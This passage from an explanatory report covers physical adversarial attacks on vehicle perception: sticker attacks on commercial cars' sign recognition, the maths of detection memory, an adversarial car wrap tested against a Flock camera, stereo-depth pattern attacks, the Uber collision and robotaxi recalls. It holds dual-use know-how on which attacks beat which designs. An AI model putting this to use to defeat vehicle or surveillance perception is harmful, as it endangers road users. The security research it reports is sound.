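In videos of people wearing printed AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, the combination reached an AP of 100%. This is weak evidence that ASD helps, because the trained detector alone reached 99% and 100%. The clothes had also been made against an undefended detector, which the earlier clothes experiment showed to be a weak test.

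### Does protection carry over?

Training on ordinary occlusion slows an attacker down but gives little protection against longer attacks. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on images with random, unoptimised patches. An attack with 10 optimisation steps caused errors on 54.7% of images, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. The patch-trained classifier's error rate rose to 93.8% with 100 steps and 97.5% with 1,000.

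In theory, training on adversarial patches should help more against occlusion than training on occlusion helps against patches. The patch threat model includes leaves, so training that actually lowered the maximum loss for every image would also protect against leaves of the same size as the patches and in the same positions.

The inner step finds only an approximate maximum, and only on training images. The patches are also unlike most occluders. PBCAT strongly alters about 12% of a typical pedestrian's box, and even there the limit of 64 brightness steps usually leaves the body partly visible. A van that hides half a pedestrian is far outside what the detector was trained on. Neither Rao and colleagues nor *PBCAT* reports a test with ordinary occluders, so protection against them remains an assumption.

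Pasting cut-out objects over pedestrians could also make unknown objects harder to detect, because the pasted objects are usually unlabeled and the detector learns to ignore them. The studies described here did not measure this effect.

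## What happens in deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far measured a model's output on single images. In a car or a security camera, later steps process that output, and they can correct an error or make it worse.

### What a product adds to the model

The automated test car that Uber ran in 2018 had all the usual additional parts, which NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes. The car combined data from a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A tracker linked successive detections of the same object and calculated its speed and direction. The software predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. A decision rule then determined whether to steer, slow down or brake.

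Simpler products also have such rules. Many ordinary cars show the speed limit on the dashboard, but they may not update it until they pass the sign, because the new limit doesn't apply before then. A patch that makes the detector miss the sign in half of the frames may therefore not change what the driver sees.

### Traffic-sign attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They list five car models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but do not say which four they tested.

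The researchers rebuilt three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers on real signs. They optimised each attack on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, because the cars' software is secret. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack. Testing each function against every pairing of attack and substitute model gave 30 combinations. For each one, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

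In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. The other two worked in all three runs, and both made the same car miss a stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. The original rates did not predict which attacks would work. RP2, one of the two that succeeded, had the lowest reported rate at 18.9%, while FTE had the highest at 89.8% and failed on every car.

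The two averages measure different things, since the earlier one is based mostly on single frames and the new one on whole drives past a sign. Three runs are also too few to rule out a moderately effective attack, because one that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs in 34% of cases. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This is probably too high, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

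### How cars remember signs

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after a minute. Ordinary tracking typically retains an object for at most three seconds, but these cars store the sign's type and location until they have passed that location.

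| Car and function | Attack combinations that worked | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop signs | 0 of 6 | no |
| Car 2, stop signs | 2 of 6 | yes |
| Car 2, speed limits | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 3, speed limits | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 4, speed limits | 0 of 6 | yes |

The paper suggests that this memory is a major reason for the low success rate. It cannot be the only reason, because every attack also failed on the car without the memory, and the only car that any attack fooled has it. The cars' detectors may also differ too much from the substitute models for the attacks to transfer.

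### The mathematics of detection memory

Suppose a car has m separate moments in which it could detect a sign and store it. Let pⱼ be the probability that the attack works at moment j. A hiding attack has to work at every moment, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. If the moments are independent, the probabilities of success are

hiding = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

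appearing = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

The number of moments is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. For 30 metres, 15 metres per second and 0.1 seconds, m is 20. An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign in only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of drives. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of drives.

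The moments are not truly independent, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, the results would be the same as for a single moment, 90% for hiding and 10% for appearing. Real cases probably lie between these figures and those for independent moments. In the car tests, every combination worked either in all three runs or in none, which suggests that chance differences between moments had little effect.

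Hiding attacks are also more likely to succeed at higher speeds, because the car has less time to detect the sign. A car that can detect a sign from 50 metres away has about 22 seconds to do so at 5 miles per hour, but less than four at 30. If storing a sign takes one second, a hiding attack that has a 90% chance of working in each second succeeds in about 10% of drives at 5 miles per hour and 66% at 30. The slow car park tests may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

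Researchers normally measure success over a few stretches of road rather than at every moment. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the distance into n stretches, with a success rate fᵢ in each, and calculate

hiding = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

The exponent is the number of moments in each stretch. This formula was applied to printed stop signs at distances of up to 30 metres. The table compares the ordinary average over all distances with the result after allowing for memory.

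| Attack | Model used to optimise it: average | With memory | Six other models: average | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail if it works poorly at some distances. RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the car gets another chance to detect the sign.

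For SIB's appearing attack, the same approach gives 87.6% on the model used to optimise it and 64.2% on the other models, although the attack worked in fewer individual frames than SIB's hiding attack. These figures were calculated using assumed storage times between 0.05 and 1 second. The researchers did not test appearing attacks on the cars.

Memory also changes how much a defence helps. If a defence halves an attack's success rate at each of the 20 moments, a hiding attack's overall chance of success falls from 12% to less than one in a million, but an appearing attack's falls only from 88% to 64%.

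The result of an altering attack depends on whether the car replaces an earlier detection of a sign with a later one. If the car keeps the first detection, the attacker has to fool it from far away. If it uses the latest one, a false speed limit has to work at close range, just before the car passes the sign.

### Checking consistency over time

A product can reduce false signs by storing a sign only after several detections. Suppose it requires detections at three of the 20 moments. The appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment then succeeds in 32% of drives instead of 88%. But the hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in 68% instead of 12%, because one or two correct detections are no longer enough. These figures again assume independence, but any such rule makes appearing attacks harder and hiding attacks easier. For a stop sign, a missed detection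 may be worse than a false one, while for emergency braking a false detection can cause a rear-end collision.

Another kind of check compares an object's class with its behaviour. A "car" that moves sideways at walking pace is suspicious, as is an object whose label changes from vehicle to bicycle within a second. This check could catch a patch that works only in some frames. It is less useful against a patch that hides a person in every frame, because there is no track to examine, or against a false sign that stays in one place as a real sign would.

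*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) extends Adyolo, the detector with an added "patch" class. In a simulator, the extended version lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks and helped a robot keep track of objects in moving scenes. Although it was tested on moving scenes, it works by finding the patch and does not check for contradictions between frames.

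### A patterned car and a licence-plate camera

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a car with an adversarial texture at the DEF CON hacking conference. Working with the car channel Donut Media, he had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and driven it past a camera made by Flock, which sells licence-plate readers. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he said that they had proved the pattern was effective, and that his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, after about 31 million tests. Donut Media had not yet released a video of the car test.

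The results described in September were more modest. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras*, the camera's software was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. When the pattern covered only the body, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

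Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern only has to push the confidence below that level. The 75% threshold is his claim and does not come from a published specification.

The test shows that one fully covered car could avoid triggering one camera. Carscoops doesn't say how many attempts were made or mention a comparison with plain film over the same windows. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell the effect of the pattern from that of hiding the windows, which are an obvious feature of a car.

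### False distances from stereo cameras

An extra sensor can help if it measures something a printed pattern cannot easily change, and distance seems a good choice. However, stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side, have their own weakness.

A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one appears at almost the same position. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of F pixels, the distance to an object is

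Z = F × B / s

where s is the shift between the two positions in pixels. With F = 1,000 and B = 0.12 metres, a shift of 12 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away. To find the shift, a program looks for the position in the second picture that best matches a small area of the first. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 match about as well as 12. The program may then calculate a distance of 15 or 7.5 metres.

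*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used repeating patterns to control this error. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used automated driving program. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. The systems evaluated included neural networks and a method that combines stereo images with lidar, and existing defences did not stop the attack.

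The same error can occur without an attacker. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) lists fence stripes and other regularly spaced objects as possible causes. The researchers developed a defence that uses the similarity scores of possible matches to recognise repeating patterns and suppress the resulting errors. They tested it in simulation and with a real vehicle.

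Not every repeating pattern has this effect. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated pattern inside a small patch left the distance estimate nearly correct, at 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. But according to the University of Florida, a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it well. Both results can be true if success depends on the exact pattern and its position.

A clean second camera does not guarantee a correct distance. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a stereo camera with a scratched glass cover over one lens and the other lens left clean. The combined output showed a solid surface much closer than the real one. Stereo vision calculates distance by matching the two images, so damage to one can spoil the result.

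### The 2018 Uber collision

On March 18, 2018, Uber's test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and reported no faults. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, though, and kept changing its answer:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
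| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's class, it erased her tracking history and lost the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane. It could label an unknown object as "Other", but the next step handled that label badly by treating the object as stationary.

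When the software finally predicted a collision, another rule made it wait one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to act. The delay was meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before impact.

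The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact. A correct prediction then would have left enough room to stop, because the car could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's own braking limits.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a crash. Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

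### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

Official recall notices give more recent examples of ordinary hazards that driverless cars missed or handled badly. They do not show how often this happens, because they do not include the number of similar situations the cars handled correctly.

In May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, explains that a Zoox car that was stopped or moving very slowly might stop detecting a person lying right next to it. Zoox updated the software within two weeks. A memory like the one for traffic signs could also help here, if it kept the person marked as present until there was evidence that they had moved.

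In the same month, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions, none of which caused injuries. It attributes them to how the software detected the object or responded to it, but does not give a count for each.

In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke before braking hard. Zoox reported no injuries and recalled 105 vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). No defence can reveal what thick smoke hides from a camera, but a car can be designed to stop when it detects the smoke.

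Another Waymo recall involved an error in the decision rule, which a better detector would not have fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads the cars could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

Failures in motorway construction zones have been harder to fix. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

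*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on November 30 that, after that recall, Waymo cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, without collisions or injuries. Waymo has now recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed lanes. It has stopped driving on motorways until it has a permanent fix.
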